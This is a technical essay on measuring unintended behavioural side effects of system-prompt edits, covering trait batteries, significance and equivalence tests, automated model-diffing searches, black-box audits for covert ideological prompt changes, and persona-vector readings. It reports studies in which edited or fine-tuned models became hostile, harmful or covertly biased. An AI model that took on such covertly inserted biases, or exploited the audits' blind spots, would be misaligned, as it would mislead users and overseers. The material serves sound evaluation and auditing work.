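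The standard deviation of 20 won't hold for every trait. One of Kaplan's models gave the desired answer about 95% of the time, so its answers varied little and 30 questions were enough to detect a shift as small as about 3 points. For configurations nearer the middle of the scale, a shift had to be at least 6.5 to 11 points for 30 questions to detect it. The tester should measure each trait's standard deviation in the trial run.

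### Testing 24 traits at once

If an instruction changes nothing and the tester checks 24 traits at the 5% significance level, the tester will get 1.2 false alarms on average. If the traits are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 71%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so each trait is tested at about 0.2%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm across all the tests at or below 5%. A shift must then be at least 6.2 points to count as significant, and the smallest shift the test will detect 80% of the time rises from 5.6 to 7.8 points. Detecting a 3-point shift after the correction would take about 680 questions per trait, or more than 16,000 in total.

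A test with 100 questions is therefore enough to detect the typical side effect of a strong edit on a mid-scale trait, which was about eight points in the earlier estimate from Hunter and colleagues' data. It could easily miss the smaller shifts that milder edits probably cause.

A less strict alternative is to control the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the shifts the tester reports. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which uses each trait's p-value, the probability of a shift at least as large as the one measured if the line has no effect. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/24, the second with 0.05 × 2/24, and so on. The tester then finds the last p-value within its limit and reports that trait and every trait before it in the list.

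Suppose the café developer's test gives these results, and the other 20 traits move by less than 2 points.

| Trait | Shift | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | −13 | below 0.0001 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 |
| Hostility | +6 | 0.0027 | 0.0021 | 0.0042 |
| Impatience | +5.5 | 0.0060 | 0.0021 | 0.0063 |
| Overconfidence | +4 | 0.046 | 0.0021 | 0.0083 |

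With Bonferroni, the developer would report only the fall in sycophancy. With Benjamini–Hochberg, they would also report the rises in hostility and impatience.

Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first pass over many traits, when a false alarm only means a second look. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. Bonferroni is better when someone will act on each result, for instance by publicly blaming one line for one change in behaviour. A developer can also use both, screening with Benjamini–Hochberg and then retesting the three flagged traits on fresh questions with a Bonferroni correction for three tests. For that retest, 465 questions per trait, or about 1,400 in total, are enough to detect a shift of 3 points.

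Both corrections make real shifts easier to miss. I would name in advance the one or two traits where a shift would stop a release, such as compliance with harmful requests, and test them without correction, because missing a real shift there is much worse than a false alarm.

### Why "no significant difference" does not show safety

Suppose measured dishonesty rises by 1 point, with a standard error of 2. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.9 to +4.9, so the data are compatible with a rise of more than 4 points. Although the measured rise is far from significant, a developer would be wrong to conclude from this that the instruction has no effect on honesty. A less precise test would make that mistake easier, since with only 10 questions even a measured rise of 12 points would not be significant.

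The developer needs an equivalence test, which assumes the shift is too large and requires evidence that it isn't. Before collecting data, the developer sets an equivalence margin, the largest shift they will tolerate in either direction. They then run two one-sided tests, one for whether the true shift is below the upper limit and one for whether it is above the lower limit. The trait passes only if both tests are significant at the 5% level, which is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the shift to lie inside the margin.

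With a margin of 3, the rise of 1 point fails the equivalence test. The p-values are 0.02 for the lower limit and 0.16 for the upper one, and the 90% interval runs from −2.3 to +4.3. The rise also fails the slightly stricter rule in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), which uses the 95% interval. No measured shift could have passed here, because even a shift of zero would have a 90% interval of ±3.3, which is wider than the margin.

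The tester needs about 380 questions for a trait with no true shift to have an 80% chance of passing. The planning formula in Singh (2026), *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives 275, but at that size the trait would pass only about 60% of the time, because the measured shift can fall outside either limit. If only a rise would be harmful, the tester can skip the test against the lower limit, and 275 questions are enough.

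A developer who wants to claim that all 24 traits are within their margins does not need a Bonferroni correction, because the claim already requires every trait to pass. But if the instruction changes nothing and each trait has an independent 80% chance of passing, all 24 will pass less than 1% of the time. Raising the chance that all 24 pass to 80% takes about 800 questions per trait with a two-sided margin of 3.

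#### Setting the margin

Giving every trait the same margin would waste questions on traits that hardly matter. The table shows how many questions each example margin requires, assuming a standard deviation of 20, a true shift of zero and an 80% chance of passing.

| Trait | Largest tolerable shift | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests | Rise of 1 | 2,473 |
| Hostility | Rise of 3 | 275 |
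| Sycophancy | Rise of 5 | 99 |
| Caring about aesthetics | 10 in either direction | 35 |

Halving a margin requires four times as many questions. The first figure is probably too high in practice, since a trait that starts near zero usually varies by less than 20 points.

Researchers have justified their margins in several ways. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because that is about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores, and also reports results for margins of 5 and 7. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), which studies ways to make models cheaper to run, uses 0.3 points on a seven-point scale because the judge flagged no smaller effect as noticeable in trial runs. These margins are reasonable for translation or writing quality, but a shift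 that is small compared with the noise can still do harm.

For a chatbot, the number of people affected is a better starting point. If the café chatbot sends 10,000 replies a day, a one-point rise in average hostility could mean that 100 replies a day go from a score of 0 to 100. Before seeing any results, the developer can decide whether that is acceptable.

Companies and researchers often don't set a numerical equivalence margin in advance. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed language model was equivalent to the original, and none had a margin declared beforehand. Choosing the margin afterwards is not a substitute. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates the smallest margin each result would have passed, but describes these figures as bounds on what the data exclude, not as proof of equivalence.

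A shift can also be statistically significant and still acceptable. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four models had detectably different success rates in the two languages, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, within the 10-point margin.

#### What an average can hide

Even a trait that passes its equivalence test may have changed. Hostility could rise on half the questions and fall on the other half, leaving the average where it was. Singh found 145 comparisons in which a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original. In 128 of them, the two models had answered different questions correctly. A tester should count how many questions moved by, say, 20 points in each direction, and compare this with the count from two runs of the baseline prompt. The baseline count can be high. In Kaplan's study of cheaper models, two runs of an unmodified model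 gave different results on 9 of 40 hard problems.

The result also applies only to the settings the tester used. Kaplan's drift study fine-tuned a model on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, and compared it with a copy fine-tuned only on correct advice. When the models reasoned before answering, the difference on self-interest was −1.2 points, with a 95% interval from −3.2 to +1.4. With reasoning off, it was −30 points. A tester using a 5-point margin would have passed this model if they had tested it only with reasoning on. The experiment changed the model's training rather than its prompt, but a developer whose product can run with reasoning on or off should test a new prompt line both ways.

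### What the standard error leaves out

The standard error of 2 accounts for the choice of questions and the randomness of the replies, but not for the shift that adding any instruction, even an irrelevant one, might cause. To measure that shift, the tester can add about 20 irrelevant lines, one at a time, and record how much each one changes the scores.

If the real line shifts hostility more than all 20 sham lines do, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, because the real line would have a one in 21 chance of causing the largest shift if it were just another irrelevant instruction. This is the smallest p-value possible with 20 sham lines, so this method can't meet the Bonferroni limit for 24 traits, which would take 479 sham lines. It is more practical to divide every shift by its standard error and find the largest result in the battery for each of the 21 lines. Ranking these 21 numbers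 tests the whole battery at once, so no further correction is needed.

The tester can also use the spread of the sham results directly. Suppose the sham lines raise hostility by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5. The bluntness line's rise of 6 is then 5 points more than a typical irrelevant instruction causes, and the p-value is about 0.07, compared with 0.0027 from the ordinary paired test. The prompts almost certainly differ in hostility, but the evidence that the bluntness line's content caused the difference is much weaker. Unlike the ranking, this calculation assumes that the sham results roughly follow a bell curve.

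Testing twenty sham lines on the whole battery takes 48,000 replies, ten times as many as the original comparison. The developer can reuse those replies for later edits as long as the model and the baseline prompt stay the same.

Running the baseline prompt twice takes less work, but it doesn't measure the effect of adding an instruction. The true difference between the two runs is zero, so a large measured difference means that something is wrong with the test. In Kaplan's 40 repeat runs on self-interest, the 95% interval excluded zero twice, as expected by chance. But scores for the same unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so the tester should run both prompts on the same server where possible.

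The judge adds uncertainty too. When Kaplan had the same judge score 600 replies twice, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time, so it is consistent, but a different judge or rubric might give another answer. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors that ignore these choices were 53% to 70% too small in tests of safety and ideology. The problem may be smaller in a paired test, where shared errors cancel, but the tester should still repeat the most important comparisons with a second judge.

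Arawjo goes further, warning against ever running significance tests on a judge's raw scores, even when the judge agrees closely with people. The recommended correction is prediction-powered inference. People score a small sample of the replies, and the method uses those scores to estimate the judge's error and adjust both the result and its standard error. Arawjo's software, evalstats, requires at least 15 human-scored items. It also chooses how to calculate confidence intervals, which matters for tests with fewer than 100 questions. In Arawjo's simulations, the popular bootstrap method, which repeatedly resamples the data, was often inaccurate at that size. Kaplan used it with 30 questions, so those intervals may be somewhat inaccurate. Another library, *evalci* (2026), handles paired comparisons, grouped questions and corrections for multiple tests.

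### Rare and severe behaviour

The tester has to count individual cases of behaviour that is very rare and very harmful, such as praising Hitler, because one reply in 10,000 going from 0 to 100 raises the average score by only 0.01.

A test that finds no cases of a behaviour can rule out only rates above some limit, which depends on the number of runs. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no cases in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. With 300 runs, this is still about 5% when $p$ is 1%, so a tester who sees no cases can rule out only rates above roughly 1%. For a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 replies, the tester needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If Grok's added lines had produced antisemitic replies at that rate, a test on 300 posts would have had a 97% chance of missing them, yet a chatbot that sends a million replies a day would produce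 about 100 of them each day.

Comparing two prompts is even harder. To detect a rise from one in 10,000 replies to two in 10,000, with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the tester would need roughly 235,000 replies under each prompt.

These figures assume that the tester draws each question at random from what users ask. Asking one question 300 times shows only how the model responds to that question. The tester can find problems faster by choosing risky questions, such as hostile posts when testing an instruction to mirror tone. If the behaviour occurs in 1% of replies to those posts, 300 runs have a 95% chance of revealing it, but that rate would not apply to the product as a whole.

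In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose a way to estimate risks too rare to see in a test. They measure the probability that each question produces the harmful behaviour, which is often small but not zero. They then fit a curve to the ten riskiest questions and extend it to a larger set. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their forecasts for the riskiest question were too low about a third of the time.

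A developer could make such a forecast under each prompt and compare them. Since the forecasts can be wrong by a factor of ten, the comparison would reveal only a very large increase in risk. The researchers did not test the method on prompt edits. It also requires test questions that resemble the ones users will ask, so it cannot forecast a failure that depends on a kind of conversation the tester never included.

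## Searching for changes nobody listed in advance

A trait battery can only detect changes in traits that someone thought to include. Suppose the bluntness line makes the café chatbot stop asking about a user's savings before it gives advice. A battery that scores hostility, honesty and sycophancy would probably miss this, no matter how many questions it had.

To find such a change, the tester can collect replies under both prompts and ask a language model how they differ, but the model will nearly always name a difference, whether or not it is real. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of having one model investigate another's behaviour, such as which dishes get longer recipes in French than in English. None of the five included a statistical test, and the researchers estimated that about 40% to 95% of the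 reported patterns were false.

### Proposing differences and testing them

Pope and colleagues built an automated search that does include such a test. It compares any two versions of a model, which for a prompt edit means the same model under the baseline prompt and under the edited one. The search has six steps:

1. Sort the questions into contexts, which are groups of related questions. A context might contain 1,000 statements about narcissism, each with the question of whether the model would say it.
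2. Collect replies to the same questions from both versions, with the same sampling settings.
3. For each context, show GPT-5 20 replies from each version and ask it to describe the differences in at most 100 words. This description is the hypothesis.
4. Give a cheaper model, Qwen3-Next-80B, the hypothesis and one new reply, without revealing which version wrote it. Qwen rates from 0 to 100 how well the reply fits the first version. It does this for 80 to 400 replies per hypothesis, all to questions that GPT-5 did not see.
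5. Keep the hypotheses that helped Qwen tell the versions apart, after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for the number of hypotheses.
6. Have GPT-5 sort the surviving hypotheses into themes and cite the ones that support each theme.

Writing and testing a hypothesis cost about nine cents in fees for GPT-5 and Qwen.

A developer testing a bluntness line should change the instructions in step 3, which tell GPT-5 to focus on content more than style. Hostility often shows in tone, so GPT-5 might not report it. GPT-5 also tends to rediscover the most obvious difference, which after a bluntness edit would be shorter replies. To prevent this, the search regularly gives GPT-5 a list of themes it has already covered and asks for something else. When Pope and colleagues turned this off, more hypotheses passed the blind test, but they overlapped more.

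A hypothesis can pass even if part of it is wrong. For example, "Replies under the new prompt are shorter, ruder and less honest" would help Qwen identify the new prompt even if only the length had changed. The tester therefore has to check each claim separately before reporting that the chatbot has become dishonest.

### What AUC measures

The result of the blind test is an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen reply from the first version gets a higher rating than one from the second, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the ratings separate the two versions perfectly.

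Suppose Qwen rates three baseline replies 80, 60 and 40, and three edited-prompt replies 70, 30 and 20. Pairing each baseline reply with each edited-prompt reply gives nine pairs. The baseline reply has the higher rating in seven of them, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78.

Pope and colleagues report a within-context AUC, measured on new replies from the context that produced the hypothesis, and a cross-context AUC, measured on replies from other contexts. A hypothesis about how the chatbot discusses rent might have a high within-context AUC and a cross-context AUC near 0.5.

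Neither number shows whether a difference matters. The AUC could be close to 1 if a new prompt made a chatbot end every reply with "Good luck!", but it would be almost exactly 0.5 if the prompt made one reply in a thousand hateful.

### Finding 36 added personas

In the experiment closest to a prompt edit, Pope and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. Before each question, they put an instruction to answer like a particular sort of person, such as someone who is narcissistic, wants power or believes in Hinduism. They ran each of 36 personas four times and compared the replies with the model's replies without the instruction.

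Each persona also supplied one context of questions. The researchers left out the context that matched the added persona, so the search had to find the Hindu persona, for example, from 35 contexts about other subjects. In one example, the model was asked whether it would say that same-sex attraction is natural. The ordinary model agreed, citing current science, and added that as an AI it had no personal opinions. The Hindu persona talked about the Vedas and dharma, and GPT-5 mentioned this in its hypothesis.

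On average, 34.6 of the 35 contexts produced a hypothesis that passed the blind test. The within-context AUC averaged 0.94 and the cross-context AUC 0.88. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified each hypothesis by whether it described the added persona. In every run, at least one context produced a hypothesis that did, and on average 65% of the contexts did. The 65% is approximate, since Gemini's labels matched those of two human raters 83% and 77% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other only 77% of the time.

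The average hides large differences between personas:

| Added persona | Contexts that recovered it |
|---|---|
| Wants to influence the world | 88% |
| Believes in Hinduism | 86% |
| Narcissistic | 78% |
| Politically conservative | 61% |
| Supports gun rights | 46% |
| Opposes immigration | 38% |
| Opposes LGBTQ rights | 10% |

Pope and colleagues suggest two reasons for the low figures. The model seemed to avoid expressing opposition to LGBTQ rights at all, so better questions would not have helped much. It expressed support for gun rights only when a question touched on a relevant subject, so a wide range of questions would help detect that support.

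These results probably make the search look more sensitive than it would be for a normal edit. The researchers picked the 36 personas from a list of 135 because these show up clearly in open-ended text, and they requested each persona by name in the instruction. The experiment therefore shows that the search can find a target trait in replies about other subjects, but not that it can find an off-target shift.

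The instruction also told the model to speak as if the opinions were its own. That alone makes its replies easy to tell apart from those of a model that keeps mentioning it is an AI. Even hypotheses that failed to describe the persona had an average within-context AUC of 0.90. A sham version of the instruction, such as "answer like someone who is taking a survey", would have shown how much of the 0.94 came from the personas.

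A line in a real product's system prompt could easily have a much weaker effect. For example, if it raises a trait by six points, the trait's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25, and Qwen's ratings track those scores perfectly, the AUC is only about 0.57. With 135 hypotheses and the strictest threshold, the blind test needs about 1,300 replies for an 80% chance of detecting this shift, while the persona experiment used 80 per hypothesis. With the figures from the earlier café example, a battery could detect the same shift with about 170 questions, or 340 replies, even after a Bonferroni correction for 24 traits. The battery needs fewer replies mainly because it compares the two replies to each question, while Qwen rates one reply at a time.

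### Subtle changes and false alarms

Pope and colleagues also ran the search on three models that other researchers or they themselves had changed by training or direct editing:

- Llama 3.1 8B after training on a large collection of step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek-R1;
- Llama 3 8B after the researchers had altered ten facts stored in the model;
- Llama 2 7B after training to make it forget Harry Potter.

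The table shows how many hypotheses passed the blind test, averaged over three runs.

| Change | Statements about values and personality (135 tested) | Unfinished sentences from Wikipedia (50 tested) | Questions about common misconceptions (15 tested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten altered facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

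The altered facts are the strongest reason for an open-ended search. One altered fact was that Abel Seyler lived in Tirana, the capital of Albania, when he died. Afterwards, the model described American entertainers as political exiles with links to Albania and the Soviet Union. It also became more willing to justify harm and deception. These changes barely showed up in a standard test that asks for yes-or-no answers to the same 135 groups of statements, where the average change in probability was about 0.015.

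GPT-5 wrote 135 hypotheses in each of the three runs on the Harry Potter model, and the blind test rejected all of them, which is an encouraging result about false alarms. But none of the three case studies compares a model with itself, the direct way to count false alarms. A developer can easily do this by collecting two sets of replies under the baseline prompt and running the whole search on them. Comparing the baseline with a few versions that each add a sham line would then show what the search reports after an irrelevant edit.

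The same zero is also evidence that the search can miss real changes, because the model had changed. When it had to finish sentences from Wikipedia, it left more blanks, gave vaguer answers and got more facts wrong, although none of the hypotheses that passed mentioned Harry Potter. The statements about values gave the model little opportunity to show these changes. The search also missed a change in the model's attitude to utilitarianism. Its probability of agreeing with utilitarian statements on the yes-or-no test fell by about 0.09, but the hypothesis for that context failed the blind test.

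Sensitivity also depends on which model does the blind rating. For the altered facts, an average of 29 hypotheses per set of questions passed when Qwen did the rating, compared with 14 when Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did. A tester who finds nothing should try a second rater before concluding that nothing changed.

### Differences that appear in only a few replies

GPT-5 reads 20 replies from each version, so it will usually miss behaviour that occurs once in a hundred. Reading more replies helps, and so does comparing the two versions' replies to each question side by side. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) did both in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. For 1,000 questions that real people had asked chatbots, they had a language model list the differences between the two replies, then grouped similar differences into hypotheses. A judge then checked each hypothesis on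 500 new questions.

Kempf and colleagues report two numbers instead of an AUC. *Frequency* is the share of questions on which the judge sees the described difference, and *accuracy* is how often, on those questions, the difference goes in the predicted direction. One of their models was trained on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that it gave harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 of the 500 questions. A judge picking the direction by coin toss would have about a one in 131,000 chance of getting all 17 right.

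An AUC would have made this difference look negligible. If harmful replies always got the most extreme ratings and the other ratings were random, the AUC would be about 0.52, and the blind test would need roughly 20,000 replies to detect it at the same strict threshold. Frequency and accuracy are therefore more informative than AUC for a rare and serious harm.

The method also found changes between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that Google had not documented. The researchers counted tables and confirmed that the newer version used them in 13.9% of its replies, up from 0.7%. A battery of character-trait tests would miss this formatting change, though most developers would consider it minor.

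But the method failed on a model trained to assume that the user was a woman. The assumption never appeared in the model's replies to the 1,000 questions, few of which gave it any reason to mention the user's sex. The search instead found shorter replies and factual errors, which were side effects of the training. More replies to the same questions would probably not have helped much.

### Checking only whether the replies changed

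A tester can also skip the descriptions and simply check whether the replies have changed. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, use this approach to detect attempts to push a chatbot towards an ideology. Their black-box audit needs only the chatbot's replies, not its system prompt or internal workings, so outsiders can run it on a commercial product.

The auditor asks five general questions several times before and after a suspected change. Software converts each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The auditor then averages the embeddings from before the change ($\mu_1$) and after it ($\mu_2$), and calculates the cosine similarity of the two averages:

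$$s = \frac{\mu_1 \cdot \mu_2}{\lVert\mu_1\rVert\,\lVert\mu_2\rVert}$$

The similarity $s$ equals 1 when the two averages point in the same direction and is lower when their directions differ. To see how low $s$ could fall by chance, the auditor pools the replies to each question, splits them at random into two new groups, and recalculates $s$. The auditor repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of reshuffles in which $s$ is at least as low as the original value.

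Kröger and Barkett tested two kinds of added instruction on three models. One gave the model a religious belief, for example by telling it that it was a Christian who believed the Bible is true. The other told it to sympathize with a conspiracy theory without showing this openly, and the test questions covered ordinary politics. The researchers also compared some prompts with themselves to measure false alarms.

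| Edit | Model | Edits detected | False alarms with identical prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious belief | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious belief | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious belief | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theory | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
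| Conservative Christian worldview | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

The Grok test started from the long system prompt that xAI had published for Grok 4, which included a line about politically incorrect claims. The edited version added a line about Judeo-Christian ethics and rewrote four others, for instance to favour limited government and biblical values. All 37 detections are of this one edit, so they show that the test detects it reliably but not how well it would detect other edits. This edit was also a much larger change than adding one line about tone. The test raised no false alarms in 13 comparisons of identical prompts, but so few comparisons can't rule out a false-alarm rate as high as about 20%.

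A detection doesn't show which trait changed, in which direction, which line caused it or whether it does any harm. The chatbot's views may not have changed at all. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge that typing errors in a system prompt were enough to produce a detectable difference in earlier work with the same test. Knowing that something has changed is still useful to an outsider who can't see the prompt. But running the test every day at the 5% level would produce about 18 false alarms a year, so an outsider who gets a positive result should run a second test before accusing anyone.

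The similarity score is more useful to a developer for deciding where to look than for detecting a change, because they already know the prompt has changed and can expect almost any edit to be detectable. They can calculate the score separately for each context, under the real line and under several sham lines, and run the more intensive search where the real line lowers the score most.

The result of this kind of audit depends heavily on the questions. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) measured how much of the variation in reply similarity came from the choice of system prompt. The share averaged 24.4%, but ranged from 1.7% for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, to 42.9% for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that models can explain in different ways. Questions with one short correct answer are therefore a poor choice for such an audit.

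### Turning a discovery into a permanent test

Suppose the search finds that the café chatbot's replies under the bluntness line "are shorter, ask fewer questions and treat the user's plan as settled". The developer should first split this into three claims. Anyone can check the claim about length with a word count. For the claim about questions, the developer might add a trait called "asks for missing information", built like the rest of the battery, with test questions in which the user leaves out something important, such as the rent.

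A hypothesis found by the search has to be tested on new questions, because the search tries many hypotheses and some will fit the original replies by luck. Suppose a search tests 100 hypotheses at the 5% level without a correction, ten of them are true, and each true one has an 80% chance of passing. On average, eight true hypotheses and 4.5 false ones will pass. A second test at the same level on new questions leaves about 6.4 true ones and 0.2 false ones.

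The blind test uses replies that GPT-5 hasn't seen, but it tests the whole description at once, on questions from the same collection. The fresh test checks one claim, with the rubric that the battery will use. Madras and colleagues likewise tried to reproduce every reported pattern with 100 new queries. They warn that a pattern may hold only for questions written in a particular way, so some of the new questions should come from real users or a different writer.

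When Madras and colleagues added a correction for false discoveries to the five methods, the share of false patterns fell to roughly their 10% target, but the methods found 36% fewer true patterns for the same number of queries. A developer can keep a list of promising hypotheses that failed the stricter test and retest them after the next edit.

If the claim holds up, the developer should add the trait to the battery and keep it there even if they delete the bluntness line, because a later edit could bring the problem back. If they reword the line, they should again save some questions for the final comparison. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) did this when it studied a method of adding test cases while revising a prompt. It compared people's original and final prompts on 20 separate questions. People who used the method changed 4.25 of the 20 outcomes on average, compared with 3.25 for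 people who worked without it, a difference that chance could explain. Four people in the second group revised their prompts without changing any of the 20 outcomes.

Adding traits makes the Bonferroni correction slightly stricter. Doubling the battery from 24 traits to 48 would require about 10% more questions per trait to detect the same shift.

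## Reading trait shifts from a model's activations

The tests so far all compare replies. A developer who runs a model on their own servers can also compare its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while it processes text. Some traits correspond roughly to directions in these numbers, so a line that makes the café chatbot more hostile should move its activations along a hostility direction. Once the developer has found that direction, they can measure the shift without a judge and, in some versions of the method, without generating a reply.

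The developer needs access to the model's internals, which the companies behind GPT, Claude and Grok do not give their customers. Researchers have therefore mostly tested these methods on downloadable, open-weight models with 72 billion parameters or fewer.

### Building a persona vector

A persona vector is a model's average activation over replies that show a trait minus its average activation over replies that do not. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and Zeng and colleagues write it as

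$$v_{t,\ell} = \frac{1}{|D_t^+|}\sum_{x \in D_t^+} h_\ell(x) - \frac{1}{|D_t^-|}\sum_{x \in D_t^-} h_\ell(x)$$

Here $D_t^+$ is the set of replies that show trait $t$, $D_t^-$ is the set that do not, and $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, averaged over the tokens of reply $x$. The vector has one entry for each activation value in the layer, usually several thousand.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built a vector for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open-weight model:

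1. They described the trait as helping other people, often at a cost, without expecting anything in return.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 moral dilemmas about subjects such as charity and helping coworkers.
3. Qwen answered each dilemma ten times, five times with an instruction that encouraged altruism and five times with one that discouraged it.
4. GPT-4.1-mini rated the 500 replies for altruism from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only pairs in which the altruistic version scored at least 50 and the other version scored below 50.
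5. They averaged the activations of each group at layer 20 of 28 and subtracted.

The rating step is needed because models don't always behave as instructed. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) also discard incoherent replies. If one instruction produced more gibberish than the other, the vector would partly measure coherence.

Researchers usually check a vector by steering, which means adding it to the model's activations while the model writes. In one of Sun and Zhang's tests, Qwen had $100 and decided how much to give another player. It gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with the altruism vector added. Steering also helps researchers choose a layer. Zeng and colleagues most often got the largest effect at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b, so one model's best layer may not suit another.

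A vector can be good for measuring a trait but poor for steering it, or the reverse. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B fill in a Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. They then used linear regression to find the vector in the model's activations that best predicted each trait score. The vectors cleanly separated adjectives associated with high and low levels of each trait, but steering with them had little effect on open-ended text. A tester who wants to measure a trait should therefore check whether the vector's readings separate new replies that people have scored as high or low on that trait.

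### Comparing two prompts

A projection is how far a set of activations lies along a persona vector. To compare two prompts, the tester:

1. extracts the vectors, using questions that will not appear in the comparison;
2. collects replies to the same neutral questions, which don't ask for the trait, under the baseline prompt and the edited prompt;
3. averages the activations over the tokens of each reply, at the layer where the vector was extracted;
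4. projects both averages onto the vector and subtracts, question by question;
5. repeats the comparison with several sham lines.

If $\bar a_0$ and $\bar a_1$ are the average activations under the baseline and edited prompts, the shift in the reading is

$$r_t = \frac{(\bar a_1 - \bar a_0)\cdot v_t}{\lVert v_t \rVert}$$

The standard error comes from the question-by-question differences, as it does for judged scores.

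A shift of 3 in these units is hard to interpret without comparing it to the length of the persona vector, which is the distance between the average activations for replies that show the trait and for replies that don't. If the hostility vector has a length of 12, a shift of 3 is a quarter of that distance. Sun and Zhang didn't divide by the vector's length, which is fine for a single trait but would make traits with longer vectors appear to shift more when traits are compared.

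Researchers can also take the reading before the user has asked anything. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) project the activations at the last token of the system prompt. Their interface for designing chatbots shows predicted levels of empathy, toxicity, sycophancy and other traits, and updates them when the designer edits the prompt. This is very fast, but the reading can reflect only what the model has computed from the system prompt, and the chatbot's behaviour also depends on what users write.

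### When two traits overlap

Persona vectors for related traits usually point in partly similar directions, so a change in one trait can look like a change in another. Suppose a layer has only two activation values, the hostility vector is (1, 0), and the sarcasm vector is (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. A new line in the system prompt moves the activations by (3, 4).

This movement is five times the sarcasm vector, so it is a shift of size 5 in sarcasm alone. But its projection onto the hostility vector is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3, so a tester who had only a hostility vector would report a rise in hostility.

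With both vectors, the tester can look for the amounts of hostility, $x$, and sarcasm, $y$, that together produce the movement:

$$x\,(1,\,0) + y\,(0.6,\,0.8) = (3,\,4)$$

The second coordinate gives 0.8$y$ = 4, so $y$ is 5. The first gives $x$ + 0.6 × 5 = 3, so $x$ is 0. With more traits and thousands of activation values, least squares solves for the coefficients by finding the combination of vectors closest to the observed movement.

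Solving for the traits together makes the estimates noisier. If the activations are equally noisy in every direction and two vectors have an overlap of $c$ (their dot product when both have length 1), the standard error of each amount grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$. For the overlap of 0.6 in this example, the factor is 1.25. For an overlap of 0.95, it is about 3.2, and the tester would need roughly ten times as many questions to get the same precision as with no overlap.

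The solution also depends on which vectors the tester included. If the line made the chatbot sarcastic and the tester solved only for hostility and honesty, some of the sarcasm would probably still show up as hostility. Frising and Balcells found little overlap between their Big Five directions, but psychologists designed the Big Five to be broad and fairly distinct, and traits such as hostility, sarcasm and impatience probably overlap more.

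Users may still find the replies hostile when the hostility amount is 0. Five units of sarcasm could easily upset the café owner. Traits also don't always add up in behaviour as their vectors do. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with two persona vectors at once, both at full strength. In 40 of 171 pairs, both traits were more than 20 points weaker than when each was steered separately.

### What readings have detected

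Sun and Zhang provide the closest test of whether readings change with the prompt. They had Qwen play six economic games under five altruistic instructions, five selfish ones and no instruction. Altruistic instructions raised both the judge's ratings and the projections onto the altruism vector, and games with higher ratings tended to have higher projections.

With selfish instructions, however, both measures were about the same as with no instruction. The model may already have been so selfish that the instructions had little to change. Or selfishness may have its own direction, so a vector built from altruistic replies would measure it poorly. The steering results give some support to the second explanation, since subtracting the altruism vector had weak and erratic effects, and subtracting a lot of it made Qwen offer more money in two of the games. A developer worried about hostility would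 therefore do better to build a hostility vector than to look for a fall in kindness.

The altruism test was also easy because its instructions asked for altruism directly, as did those the researchers had used to build the vector. GPT-4.1-mini both chose the replies for the vector and judged the games, which Sun and Zhang acknowledge could make the results circular. If GPT-4.1-mini rates warm language as altruistic, the vector will partly measure warm language, and its readings will agree with the model's judgments because both reflect that language rather than altruism.

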